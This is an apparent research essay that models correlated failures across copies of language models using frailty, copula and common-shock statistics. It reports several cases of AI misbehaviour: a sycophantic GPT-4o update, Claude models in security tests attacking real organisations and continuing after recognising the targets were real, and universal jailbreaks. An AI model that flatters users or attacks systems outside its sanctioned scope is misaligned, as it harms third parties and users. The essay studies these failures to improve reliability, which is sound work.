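Kim and colleagues measured the second factor for pairs of different models, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

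At equal accuracy, models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. Using different vendors may therefore provide less protection as models improve.

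Models with different names can also behave almost identically, in which case an operator gains almost nothing by using one to check the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. In the extreme case, a copy that made all the same mistakes as the model it graded would give that model a perfect score.

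### Whether difficulty explains the agreement

Some questions are hard for every model, so models might fail on the same questions without sharing any particular flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, by Jo and colleagues, argues that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline we choose, particularly on how much agreement we attribute to difficulty.

The objection is strong against simple baselines such as the 33% baseline for Helm, which assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. If one option instead attracted 76% of wrong answers and the others attracted 12% each, two models that err independently would agree 61% of the time when both erred (0.76² + 2 × 0.12²), about the rate Kim and colleagues found. Tieman and Markou allow for tempting options by using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers cluster on each question. They still find that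 models tend to share fewer wrong answers when their responses to unrelated prompts are less alike, as measured by data compression, though the association is modest.

The voting arrangement in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison between copies of one model and different models. Their reported statistics imply that two copies of Mistral Small failed together about 20 percentage points more often than independent agents would. When Gemma, which has different weights and a different developer, replaced one copy, the excess was about 15 points, or roughly three quarters as large. Those 15 points presumably reflect missions that are hard for both models, and the other 5 reflect weaknesses that the copies share but Gemma does not.

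This split is approximate, because another substitute model might have shared more or fewer of Mistral Small's weaknesses. Some of the apparent difficulty could also come from the test itself. Any model would fail if a mission needed more than 160 tokens or if the code that marks the answers had a mistake.

The copies' failures are still dependent. When the first copy fails on a randomly chosen mission, the second also fails 91% of the time, whatever the explanation. The frailty may represent mission difficulty, in which case difficulty is the shared cause and the objection does not refute the existence of one.

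An operator can see some causes of difficulty in advance. The missions came from six generators, and the published counts combine them. Suppose that the generators were equally common, and that copies always failed on missions from two of them, failed independently 36% of the time on a third, and never failed on the other three. Each copy would then fail on 39.3% of missions, and two copies would both fail on 35.5%. The measured figures for the control pair were 39.4% and 35.8%. In this hypothetical case, mission type accounts for all the dependence, so an operator could check the type and send missions of the two types that copies always fail elsewhere. If difficulty instead varied unpredictably within each type, the frailty would remain hidden and the operator could only estimate its distribution.

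### A Clayton copula for four copies and for a thousand

The control pair's counts are enough to fit a Clayton copula. Each copy succeeded on 60.6% of missions, and both succeeded on 57.1%. With the copula on the survival side, as a gamma frailty implies, θ has to satisfy

(2 × 0.606^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) = 0.571

The unrounded counts give θ = 11.5, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.85. With the copula on the failure side, the same counts give θ = 7.3 and a tau of 0.79. Both models reproduce the same table exactly.

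For n copies, the survival version predicts that all of them succeed with probability (n × 0.606^(−θ) − n + 1)^(−1/θ). For four copies, this is 53.7%, and the failure version gives 54.4%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 717 missions with four copies of Mistral Small, and all four copies succeeded in 53.3% of them. Four independent copies would all have succeeded in about 13.5%.

Both versions therefore pass, but the test is easy. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that any joint distribution that matches the success rates of single copies and pairs in the four-copy test must give a figure between 50.8% and 55.7%. The invented case with six types of mission gives 52.8% without using a gamma distribution.

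The next table extends the three models to a thousand copies.

| Model | Two copies both fail | None of 4 fails | None of 1,000 fails | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | 15.5% | 13.5% | 10⁻²¹⁷ | 10⁻⁴⁰⁵ |
| Clayton copula for survival | 35.8% | 53.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Clayton copula for failure | 35.8% | 54.4% | 45% | 15% |
| Six types of mission (invented) | 35.5% | 52.8% | 50% | 33% |
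| Measured | 35.8% | 53.3% | – | – |

For small groups, the choice among the three dependent models has little practical effect. If three copies vote, the majority is wrong on between 38% and 40% of missions under each model. A single copy is wrong on 39.4%, so adding two more barely changes the error rate. An operator who assumed independence would expect the vote to lower it to 34%.

The models' predictions agree to within two percentage points for four copies but differ widely for a thousand, where the probability that every copy fails ranges from 15% to 33%. Running more missions with two copies each would not distinguish between the models, because such a test determines only the mean and variance of q. How often a thousand copies all succeed depends on how many missions have q well below 0.1%, and how often they all fail depends on how many have q above about 99.9%.

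The thousand-copy figures are therefore extrapolations from an assumed shape. The sample size adds further uncertainty, but less than the gap between the models. In the survival version, the 95% interval for the overlap allows θ to lie between about 9 and 14, so the probability that none of 1,000 copies fails, estimated at 33%, could be anywhere from 29% to 38%.

Applying the fit to rare failures would be even riskier. If each copy failed only 0.1% of the time and the values of θ stayed the same, the survival version would predict a 1.2% chance that a second copy fails when the first does, while the failure version would predict 91%. Mistral Small failed nearly two in five of these missions, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about which prediction would be closer for rare failures such as successful jailbreaks of a well-defended model.

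## Failures that hit every copy at once

In both Clayton models of Mistral Small's errors, the chance that every copy fails keeps falling as the number of copies grows. For a thousand copies, it is 25% in one model and 15% in the other. In the invented case with six types of mission, it stays at 33% however many copies we add, because copies always fail on two of the types. We call this remaining probability an all-fail floor.

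The floor matters most to someone who uses copies as backups for one another. Enough copies would make total failure as rare as we like if there were no floor, but a floor of 0.5% keeps the risk at or above 0.5% no matter how many copies we add.

### Why a frailty gives no floor

Let q be the probability that a copy fails once we know the shared cause. Copies fail independently given q, so all n of them fail with probability E[qⁿ]. If q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks to 0 as n grows. If q is exactly 1, qⁿ equals 1 for every n. Since qⁿ always lies between 0 and 1, the dominated convergence theorem lets us take the limit inside the average, which gives

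all-fail floor = P(q = 1)

When a frailty Z multiplies a hazard, a copy fails with probability q = 1 − exp(−ZH). If Z and H are finite, q is less than 1 in every cluster, so the floor is zero. When the copula joins failure probabilities instead, q = G^Z with G below 1, and q equals 1 only if Z is 0. The floor is therefore zero in both constructions if the frailty is always finite and positive. The same holds for every Archimedean copula that works for any number of copies, since each has such a frailty.

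Letting Z be infinite with some probability π would force a floor, but the Laplace transform would no longer be a valid generator. For any positive s, exp(−sZ) would be 0 in those clusters, so the transform would jump from 1 at s = 0 to 1 − π just above it, and a generator must be continuous. In the failure construction, we would need Z = 0 with probability π. Then ψ would level off at π, but a generator must fall to 0.

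P(q = 1) is often exactly zero for language models too, because a copy that samples from all possible tokens always has some tiny chance of producing a correct answer. But if q is 99.9999%, a thousand copies will all fail together 99.9% of the time, and a million copies will all fail together 37% of the time. For any realistic number of copies, a q this close to 1 has the same effect as a floor. An exact floor needs a cause that sampling cannot undo, such as a broken filter that blocks every answer.

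### Common shocks and the beta factor

Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published the classic model of common shocks in 1967. In their model, each set of components has its own shock, which arrives at random at a constant rate and destroys every component in the set. A component lasts until the first shock that hits a set containing it. Three components form seven such sets, but a thousand copies would form about 10³⁰¹, so a usable model has to leave most of them out.

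Suppose we keep only one shock for each copy, with rate λ, and one global shock that hits every copy, with rate μ. All n copies then survive past time t with probability exp(−(nλ + μ)t). The global shock arrives by time t with probability 1 − exp(−μt). This probability is the all-fail floor, and it doesn't depend on the number of copies. If the global shock arrives once in 1,000 days on average, the floor over 30 days is about 3%.

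Two copies fail at the same instant with probability μ/(2λ + μ). Under a shared frailty with ordinary hazards, that probability is zero. A high Z makes both copies likely to fail early, but each still fails at its own random moment.

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simpler version, the beta-factor method, in 1975. If a component fails with probability Q, a share β of that probability comes from a cause common to the whole group, and the rest comes from independent failures. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual, gives the defining assumption that all components in the group fail when the common cause occurs.

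Two backup generators with Q = 1% and β = 10% both fail with probability 0.1% + (0.9%)², or 0.108%, about 11 times the 0.01% expected under independence. A third generator reduces the probability that all fail only to 0.1%, and a fourth makes almost no difference. The method itself omits the small (0.9%)² term, which is the probability that independent failures coincide.

Analysts group components by what they have in common, such as design, installation, maintenance and surroundings. Copies of a model have the same design by definition, and copies in one service usually share much of the rest. Analysts of US nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed methods, some of which allow a common cause to disable only part of a group.

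### A thousand copies with the same pairwise failure rate

Suppose that 1,000 copies each fail 1% of the time and that any two both fail with probability 1/199, or about 0.5%. If one copy fails, another fails about half the time. A Clayton copula for failure with θ = 1 produces these rates, and for n copies it gives

P(all n fail) = 1/(n/0.01 − n + 1) = 1/(99n + 1)

This is 1/100 for one copy, 1/199 for two and 1/99,001 for a thousand.

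A common shock can produce the same two rates. With probability 0.005 the shock occurs and every copy fails, and otherwise each copy fails independently with probability 1/199. Then

P(one copy fails) = 0.005 + 0.995/199 = 0.01

P(two copies fail) = 0.005 + 0.995/199² = 1/199

In beta-factor terms, β is 50%. All thousand copies fail together with probability 0.005, since independent failures add almost nothing. That is 495 times the Clayton figure, although a test on pairs of copies would give identical results under both models. The ratio is 1.5 for three copies, 5 for ten and 50 for a hundred.

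A gamma frailty that multiplies a hazard also matches the two rates if its variance is about 95. A copy then fails with probability 1 − exp(−1.61Y), where Y has a gamma distribution with shape 1/95 and scale 1. The probability that 1,000 copies all fail is the average over Y of this expression raised to the power 1,000, which is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. A positive stable frailty, which leads to the Gumbel copula, needs α = 0.586 to match the same rates.

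The four models have the same marginal and pairwise rates, but they differ as follows.

| Model | At least 1 of 1,000 fails | At least 500 fail | At least 900 fail | All 1,000 fail | All of a million fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton copula for failure | 7.3% | 0.70% | 0.11% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |
| Clayton copula for survival | 7.5% | 0.69% | 0.12% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| Gumbel copula for survival | 44% | 0.58% | 0.29% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
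| Common shock | 99.4% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The Gumbel copula has no floor, but its all-fail probability falls so slowly that the lack of a floor hardly matters. Going from a thousand copies to a million reduces the probability by only a third, because the positive stable frailty has a heavy tail. An operator who saw all 1,000 copies fail on about one request in 700 could not conclude that a common shock caused the failures.

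The models' estimates also differ much less for large failures than for total ones. In all four, the chance that at least half of the copies fail is between 0.5% and 0.7%, and it is higher under both Clayton copulas than under the common shock. The factor of 495 arises because, under the Clayton copula, the last few copies very rarely fail as well. That factor is the relevant one if the copies are backups and one correct answer is enough, but if 900 people receiving dangerous advice is nearly as bad as 1,000, the relevant factor is about five.

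The choice of model has the opposite effect when a single failure is enough to cause harm. Under the common shock model, at least one of the thousand copies fails on nearly every request, because independent failures account for half of the marginal failure rate. Under either Clayton copula, more than nine in ten requests produce no failures.

### Questions that defeated all 67 models

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compares copulas with real data on joint failure. Its author, Josef Chen, collected answers from 67 models to 330 questions in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The marking program scored all 67 models as wrong on 17 questions (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

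Chen then used copulas fitted to the failure rates of pairs to calculate how often this should happen. A Gaussian copula gives each model a hidden, normally distributed score on every question, correlated with the other models' scores, and the model errs when its score falls below a cut-off. The Gaussian copula predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1% with one correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. A Clayton copula predicted 2.6%. At these rates, all the models would be wrong together on seven to nine questions, about half the number observed.

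The gap grew with the number of models. Chen drew random groups of each size and found that the one-correlation Gaussian copula was accurate for two models, as its fitting guarantees, but that all 67 failed together about 2.5 times as often as it predicted. Chen proposes a common shock as the explanation, since it would make the gap widen in this way. On MATH-Hard, a more difficult set, all 67 models were scored as wrong on 13 of 298 questions. That was 8.3 times the prediction, mostly because the correlations were lower, which reduced the prediction. With the correlation set to its MATH-500 value, the ratio was 3.3.

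The evidence suggests that the Gaussian and Clayton families do not fit, but it does not support Chen's broader conclusion that no exchangeable copula fitted to the pairwise rates could account for the excess. A common-shock mixture is also exchangeable, because the shock affects all models alike. In de Finetti's representation of this mixture, q equals 1 with probability π and takes a lower value otherwise.

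An ordinary shared frailty might also have fit the data without a shock. Chen's figures imply that the average model missed about 24% of the MATH-500 questions and that two models both missed about 16%. With those rates, a Gumbel copula for survival predicts that all 67 models fail together on 7% or 8% of questions, more than the 5.2% observed. A frailty distribution with a tail between those of the gamma and the positive stable would presumably match the data.

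More seriously, the models may not have failed these questions. A wrong answer key marks every correct answer as an error, which looks like a common shock. Chen's paper treats the 17 questions as model failures, but the audit reported on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE*, traced all such mathematics questions to evaluation errors. If the true count on MATH-500 is zero out of 330, the all-wrong rate is probably below 1%. The Gaussian and Clayton predictions would also need recalculating because they depend on the same marking.

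In a test of copies, too, marking errors would be most common among the questions that suggest a floor. There are usually few such questions, so someone can check each by hand.

Chen's results on programming are less exposed to this problem. The test used 63 difficult competition problems, and Chen kept a problem only if the marking program accepted a known correct solution written in Python. Eighteen models each wrote a program for every problem. On five problems, or 7.9%, none of the 18 programs passed. The one-correlation Gaussian copula predicted about 1.6 such problems, and the version with separate correlations predicted about three. The difference between five and three could easily be due to chance, so these results show that all 18 models fail on some problems but provide little evidence about whether a common shock is needed to explain those failures.

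A third test changed the format of the questions. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, at least one of 52 models chose the right option. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. A panel of five language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all 18 models were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. That count depends heavily on the panel's rule, falling to 3 if one judge's approval is enough and rising to 19 if approval must be unanimous.

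Guessing probably explains much of the difference between formats. If 52 models each picked one of four options at random, they would all be wrong on about three questions in ten million, whereas a random guess at a written answer almost never succeeds. Multiple choice might give copies of a single model much less protection, because if the model strongly prefers one wrong option, nearly every copy will choose it.

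All of these tests used different models, each answering once. The floor for copies of one model could be higher, because the copies can all fail on a question that another model would answer correctly. It can't exceed the marginal failure rate, because each copy fails whenever all of them do. The best model on MATH-500 was marked wrong on 16.4% of questions, and on 11.2% of questions it was wrong while some other model was right. The floor for copies of that model would be at least 11% if every copy made those same errors, but it could be close to zero if the errors varied from copy to copy. Asking the model each question many times would show how much they vary.

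### An update that changed every copy

Everything so far concerns requests, but some shared causes affect copies that are doing unrelated work. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

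Whether this was a common shock depends on what we count as a failure. If we count a copy as failed whenever it runs a version that its developer would not knowingly have released, then every copy with the update failed. Adding more of them would have given no protection, since each would have had the same fault. The copies may not all have changed at the same instant, because a rollout and its reversal both take time.

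If a failure is instead a single harmful answer, the update looks more like an increase in the frailty. Each answer still depended on the request and on random sampling. A harmful answer was much more likely when someone described a plan to stop taking medication than when someone asked for a currency conversion, which offers little opportunity for flattery. OpenAI's accounts give no failure rate for either version, so we can't tell whether the update multiplied the hazard by a similar factor on all requests or mainly affected emotional conversations.

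In both cases the relevant cluster is a period of time or a version of the model, not a request. A developer could have tested the old version on a million requests without learning how likely the next update was to go wrong.

### A misconfiguration that put every run at risk

The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 also had a shared cause, but not every copy failed. The company was testing Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misconfiguration in environments built by its testing partner, Irregular, let them reach the internet, and some of them attacked real organisations.

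Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have obtained internet access. The search found six runs, in three incidents, in which Claude broke into a real system. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, of one run, in records the first search had missed.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the failure rate under the misconfiguration, because many of the runs may have had no internet access and Anthropic does not say how many had it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* refers only to "a few interactions" with environments in which internet access was unintentionally available.

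Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A shared frailty would produce this sort of repeated error, with the matching names as part of the cause.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments give better evidence on whether every copy would have failed. Researchers took the record of an incident up to a critical point and had the model continue from there many times, which is equivalent to putting many copies in the same situation. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to publishing a malicious software package, about 23% of the continuations did not take the next step. At the point where Opus 4.7 first came across the real company, about 17% did not. So q was around 0.8 for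 the next step in both cases, high enough for most copies to continue but far too low for all of a thousand copies to.

In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. Replays from that point suggest that this was lucky, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. When the researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning saying that the environment was real, the model stopped in every replay. It stopped in none when the sentence said that the environment was simulated. The number of replays was limited, but they suggest that one shared piece of text could move q from about 0 to about 1. A mistaken system prompt that reached every copy might have a similar effect.

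Anthropic also asks whether a model's successive decisions to stop are independent. Suppose a run has a 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions. If the blocks are independent, the chance that the run is still going is 32% after 20 blocks and 0.3% after 100. If instead 5.5% of runs stop in the first block and the rest never stop, that chance stays at 94.5% however long the run lasts. The probability then has a floor, as it does when a failure can hit every copy at once, but here the floor applies across repeated decisions instead of across copies. Anthropic says it does not know which case is closer to the truth.

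In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. These figures probably overstate the rates in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. They show that models can fail at very different rates in the same kind of trap, and that even the worst model did not fail every time.

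Using models from different developers would not have removed the shared cause. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests also gave its models internet access. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. In nuclear safety terms, these were components of different design in the same environment. A frailty attached to one model's weights would not capture this source of dependence.

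### Universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined, although some of the newer systems took its experts much longer to break. Since all copies of a model have the same weights, a method that works on one is likely to work on the rest, unless they have different filters or system prompts.

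A "universal" method works across a wide range of requests, but not necessarily every time. A method with the 20% success rate that Hughes and colleagues found for re-sent prompts would affect about 200 of 1,000 copies, and the chance of all 1,000 failing would be negligible. Such a method affects the statistics mainly by linking different kinds of request. Questions about explosives and malware might count as separate clusters in ordinary traffic, but a single method of attack can raise the frailty of both.

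We also can't estimate from past traffic how often this will happen. Marshall and Olkin's shocks arrive at random at a fixed rate, whereas an attacker chooses when to use a jailbreak and can send it to as many copies as the service allows. The rate may be zero until someone finds the jailbreak and very high the next day.

A jailbreak can be harmful without putting a floor under the probability that every copy fails. If 1,000 copies receive a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, and they fail independently given that they receive it, the chance that all of them fail is about 10⁻⁴⁶, but about 900 will still give a harmful answer.

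## Copies under different conditions, and failures that spread

So far, the frailty has been one fixed number shared by every copy in a cluster. Copies in a real service have different system prompts, tools, software versions and servers, so they may not all face the same risk. Their risk can also change over time, for example when one failure leads to others or when the developer fixes a weakness.

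### Frailties that are related but not equal

A correlated frailty model gives each unit its own frailty Zᵢ and lets the frailties be correlated. Units still fail independently given all the frailties. The probability that two units both survive is the average of exp(−Z₁H₁ − Z₂H₂). A shared frailty is the special case where Z₁ and Z₂ are always equal.

Gupta (2018), in *Association Measures in the Bivariate Correlated Frailty Model*, describes a version that builds each frailty from two parts, Z₁ = Y₀ + Y₁ and Z₂ = Y₀ + Y₂, where the three Ys are independent gamma variables. Y₀ represents what the two units have in common. If each frailty has mean 1 and variance θ, and their correlation is ρ, then

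P(both survive) = [1 + θ(H₁ + H₂)]^(−ρ/θ) × [(1 + θH₁)(1 + θH₂)]^(−(1−ρ)/θ)

Setting ρ = 1 gives back the Clayton model, and ρ = 0 makes the units independent.

Suppose a service has 1,000 copies, 500 in each of two server pools. On any given day, all copies in a pool have the same frailty, with θ = 2, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing. If one copy fails, each other copy in the same pool has a 2.9% chance of failing that day, and each copy in the other pool has a 2.0% chance if ρ = 0.5. To find the chance that no copy fails all day, we replace H₁ and H₂ with the total cumulative hazard of each pool, which is 500 times that of one copy.

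A nested Archimedean copula handles the pools differently. It joins the copies in each pool with an inner copula and then joins the two pools with an outer one:

P(all survive) = ψ₀(ψ₀⁻¹(C_A) + ψ₀⁻¹(C_B))

Here C_A is the probability that every copy in pool A survives, C_B is the same probability for pool B, and ψ₀ is the outer generator. The formula is safe to use only if dependence within a pool is at least as strong as dependence between pools. With Clayton copulas, the inner θ must be at least as large as the outer θ. For other generators, it is enough that the derivative of ψ₀⁻¹(ψ₁(s)) is completely monotone, where ψ₁ is the inner generator.

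Some such condition is necessary because anything that links the pools also links the copies within each pool. In the extreme case where two copies in pool A each fail exactly when a certain copy in pool B fails, the two copies in pool A must also fail together.

The table compares four models of the two pools. The nested model has an inner θ of 2 and an outer θ of 1.

| Model | Second copy fails, same pool | Second copy fails, other pool | None of 1,000 fails |
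|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated frailties (ρ = 0) | 2.9% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Correlated gamma frailties (ρ = 0.5) | 2.9% | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| Nested Clayton copula | 2.9% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| One shared frailty (ρ = 1) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 21.7% |

The two middle models give the same results for every pair of copies but different results for the whole service. Bendel and colleagues cite a proof by Okhrin and coauthors that the copulas of all pairs completely determine a nested Archimedean copula. But applying that proof requires knowing each pair's copula at every failure rate and that the full copula is nested, and a test at one failure rate can't establish either.

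Nesting also requires a strict hierarchy, which copies often lack. One request can go to both pools, and each pool handles many requests, so neither grouping sits inside the other. A correlated frailty model can handle this by making each copy's frailty the product of one number for its request and another for its pool. If the logarithms of those numbers are normally distributed, the frailties are log-normal, and the covariances between pairs of log-frailties determine their dependence.

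### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes copies of the same model performing differently because of the servers they ran on. Three faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. By then the company was running Claude on hardware from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, so copies with identical weights did not necessarily run identical software.

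The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of them, to servers configured for much longer inputs. After the company changed how it balanced load between servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August (also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). On Amazon's Bedrock service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it was below 0.0004%. The other two faults disrupted the choice of tokens, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

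About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during the period. The share of answers that were worse could be much smaller. Suppose that 0.8% of requests are misrouted and each user sends 50. If the system routes every request independently, 33% of users have at least one misrouted message, usually just one. If it always keeps a user on the same server, only 0.8% of users are affected, but all 50 of their messages are misrouted. Anthropic's routing fell between these cases, since follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

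A single frailty for all copies of Sonnet 4 would miss this structure, because copies ran on different types of server and a user's successive messages were likely to go to the same type. Anthropic reports how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how often those servers gave wrong answers, so we can't estimate how much the fault raised the hazard.

### When different conditions protect

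All the models of the two pools make joint failure at least as common as it would be under independence. Different conditions can also make it rarer. In 1989 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs to programs that teams had written using different methods. Let q_A(x) and q_B(x) be the probabilities that a copy under condition A and a copy under condition B fail on request x. If the copies fail independently given the request, then

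P(both fail) = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance is negative if the requests that are hard under one condition tend to be easy under the other. Suppose some copies have a calculator and others have web search, and half of requests involve arithmetic and the other half recent news. The calculator copies fail on 2% of arithmetic requests and 18% of news requests, and these rates are reversed for the search copies. Every copy fails on 10% of requests overall. Two calculator copies both fail on 1.64% of requests, but a calculator copy and a search copy both fail on only 0.36%, compared with 1% under independence.

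A shared frailty can't produce this result because it rules out negative dependence. A correlated frailty can, because its cross-ratio is 1 plus the product of the correlation between the two frailties and their coefficients of variation (standard deviations divided by means), all measured among pairs that have survived so far. Gupta notes that a negative correlation brings this ratio below 1. Gamma frailties with a common part Y₀ can't be negatively correlated, but log-normal frailties can.

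Mixing conditions helps on average even without a negative covariance. Since (q_A − q_B)² is never negative, E[q_A·q_B] is at most the average of E[q_A²] and E[q_B²]. This means that both copies in a mixed pair fail no more often than the average of the joint failure rates for two A copies and two B copies. If one kind is much less reliable, two copies of the better kind may still be the safest choice. A negative covariance seems unlikely for copies that differ only in their system prompt, because shared weights probably make many requests hard under any prompt.

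### What one failure reveals about the others

Contagion means that one failure causes others, as when an attacker reuses a successful wording or an agent passes a bad instruction to its peers. Under a shared frailty, the failures do not cause one another, but they can look the same as failures spread by contagion.

Suppose a cluster of copies shares a gamma frailty with mean 1 and variance θ. Let k be the number of failures so far, and let A be the sum of the copies' cumulative baseline hazards, counting each failed copy only up to its failure. By Bayes's rule, the average frailty given this history is

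(1 + kθ) / (1 + θA)

An observer would estimate each surviving copy's hazard as the baseline hazard times this number. The first failure raises k from 0 to 1, which multiplies the estimate by 1 + θ, the Clayton model's cross-ratio. The second failure multiplies it by (1 + 2θ)/(1 + θ).

For example, let θ = 2 and let the copies' baseline hazards add up to 0.1 per day. After ten days without a failure, the estimated frailty has fallen from 1 to 1/3. If a copy then fails, the estimate rises to 1. Ten more days without a failure lower it to 0.6. The true Z stays the same throughout, and the failure does not affect the other copies.

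The copies might instead have no hidden frailty, with each failure directly raising the others' hazards according to the same formula. Every pattern of failure times would have the same probability as before, because those probabilities depend only on the hazard given the history. No amount of data on failure times could therefore distinguish the two explanations. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller pointed out the same ambiguity in accident counts, where a cluster may reflect either accident-prone people or accidents that lead to more accidents.

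Contagion doesn't have to follow this formula. Under a fixed gamma frailty, the estimated hazard falls only as copies survive further exposure. But an attacker might lose interest overnight even if the service is idle, and a patch can reduce every copy's risk at once. A burst of failures followed by a sudden drop would therefore be evidence against a fixed frailty, but it would not establish contagion, since the frailty might have changed.

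### Interventions and records

The most direct way to detect contagion is to insert a bad answer into the output of one randomly chosen agent in a test with several agents. That failure carries no information about the frailty, because the researcher caused it. If the other agents then fail more often than in runs without the inserted answer, the failure has spread.

A developer can also block the route by which failures might spread. After a jailbreak succeeds, it could filter out the successful wording on a random half of its servers. If failures then rose only on the other half, that would suggest people were reusing the wording. Bhardwaj and colleagues blocked such a route by running agents in parallel, and strong dependence remained.

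When experiments are impractical, records can help show whether a failure spread between copies. For each copy, a useful log would include the text it received, the time, the account, the server, the model version and any messages from other copies. The failure may have spread if a second copy fails on the same text soon after the first, but probably did not if the second fails on unrelated text from an unconnected user. Identical text does not prove that the failure spread, since both users may have found it on the same website before either succeeded. A search for exact matches would also miss rewordings.

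Finding out which copies shared a condition can take time. On 12 September 2025, more than a week after opening its investigation, Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the list of models affected by one of that year's faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public log of service problems.

These records matter because an attacker who reuses a jailbreak changes the requests that copies receive, not how the copies respond to them. Suppose a wording works 20% of the time and makes up one request in 10,000, so that it causes failures on 0.002% of requests. If it becomes popular and makes up one request in 100, that rate rises a hundredfold to 0.2%, although the model is the same and copies may still fail independently given the text. A request-level frailty could remain accurate, but a forecast based on last week's mix of requests would be badly wrong.

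### Frailty and contagion in corporate defaults

Financial economists have studied a similar problem for two decades. Companies tend to default on their debts at around the same time, perhaps because they face the same economy, share a hidden risk or are harmed by one another's defaults. In *Common Failings*, Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007) tested whether observable factors alone could explain the clusters, using data on 2,770 US firms and 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. They predicted each firm's default rate from interest rates, the return on the stock market, the firm's own stock return and a measure of how far its assets exceeded its debts.

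They then replaced calendar time with a clock that advances by one unit whenever the predicted default rates of all surviving firms add up, over time, to one expected default. This clock runs faster in a recession than in a boom. If the predictions are right and defaults are independent given the observable factors, defaults on this clock follow a Poisson process with an average of one per unit. The number of defaults in intervals of length 8 should then have a mean and a variance of about 8.

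The mean was 8.3, but the variance was 14.9. Das and colleagues rejected the hypothesis for all five interval lengths they tried, and again after adding industrial production to the predictions. They list missing factors, a frailty and contagion as possible reasons.

A small hidden risk would be enough to explain this. If a gamma frailty with mean 1 and variance θ were constant within each interval and independent between intervals, the count in an interval of length c would have variance c + θc². The measured variance then implies a θ of about 0.11. One default would make another only 11% more likely. That effect would be hard to notice in pairs of firms, but it nearly doubles the variance of the total count. Tests on pairs of copies could likewise miss a weak frailty shared across a whole AI service, even if it matters for thousands of copies.

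In *Frailty Correlated Default*, Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) fitted a frailty to almost the same data. They considered it unreasonable to assume that a hidden risk stayed fixed for 25 years, so they used a frailty that drifts at random and tends to return to its average. After allowing for the observable factors, they estimated that the frailty made defaults about three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995.

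The frailty hardly improved predictions of which firms would default, but it greatly changed predictions of the total number of defaults. Of the 1,813 firms active at the start of 1998, 195 defaulted within five years. The table shows what three versions of the model predicted for that period. Each firm's own risk of default is the same in all three versions.

| Hidden risk across firms | Defaults exceeded with 5% probability | Defaults exceeded with 1% probability |
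|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |
| Same starting level, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Same throughout | 216 | 265 |

A total of 195 defaults is a bad but plausible outcome only under the last version. The middle row shows that uncertainty about the current level of a shared risk matters even if that risk never again changes for all firms at once. A developer who launches a new model faces the same kind of uncertainty.

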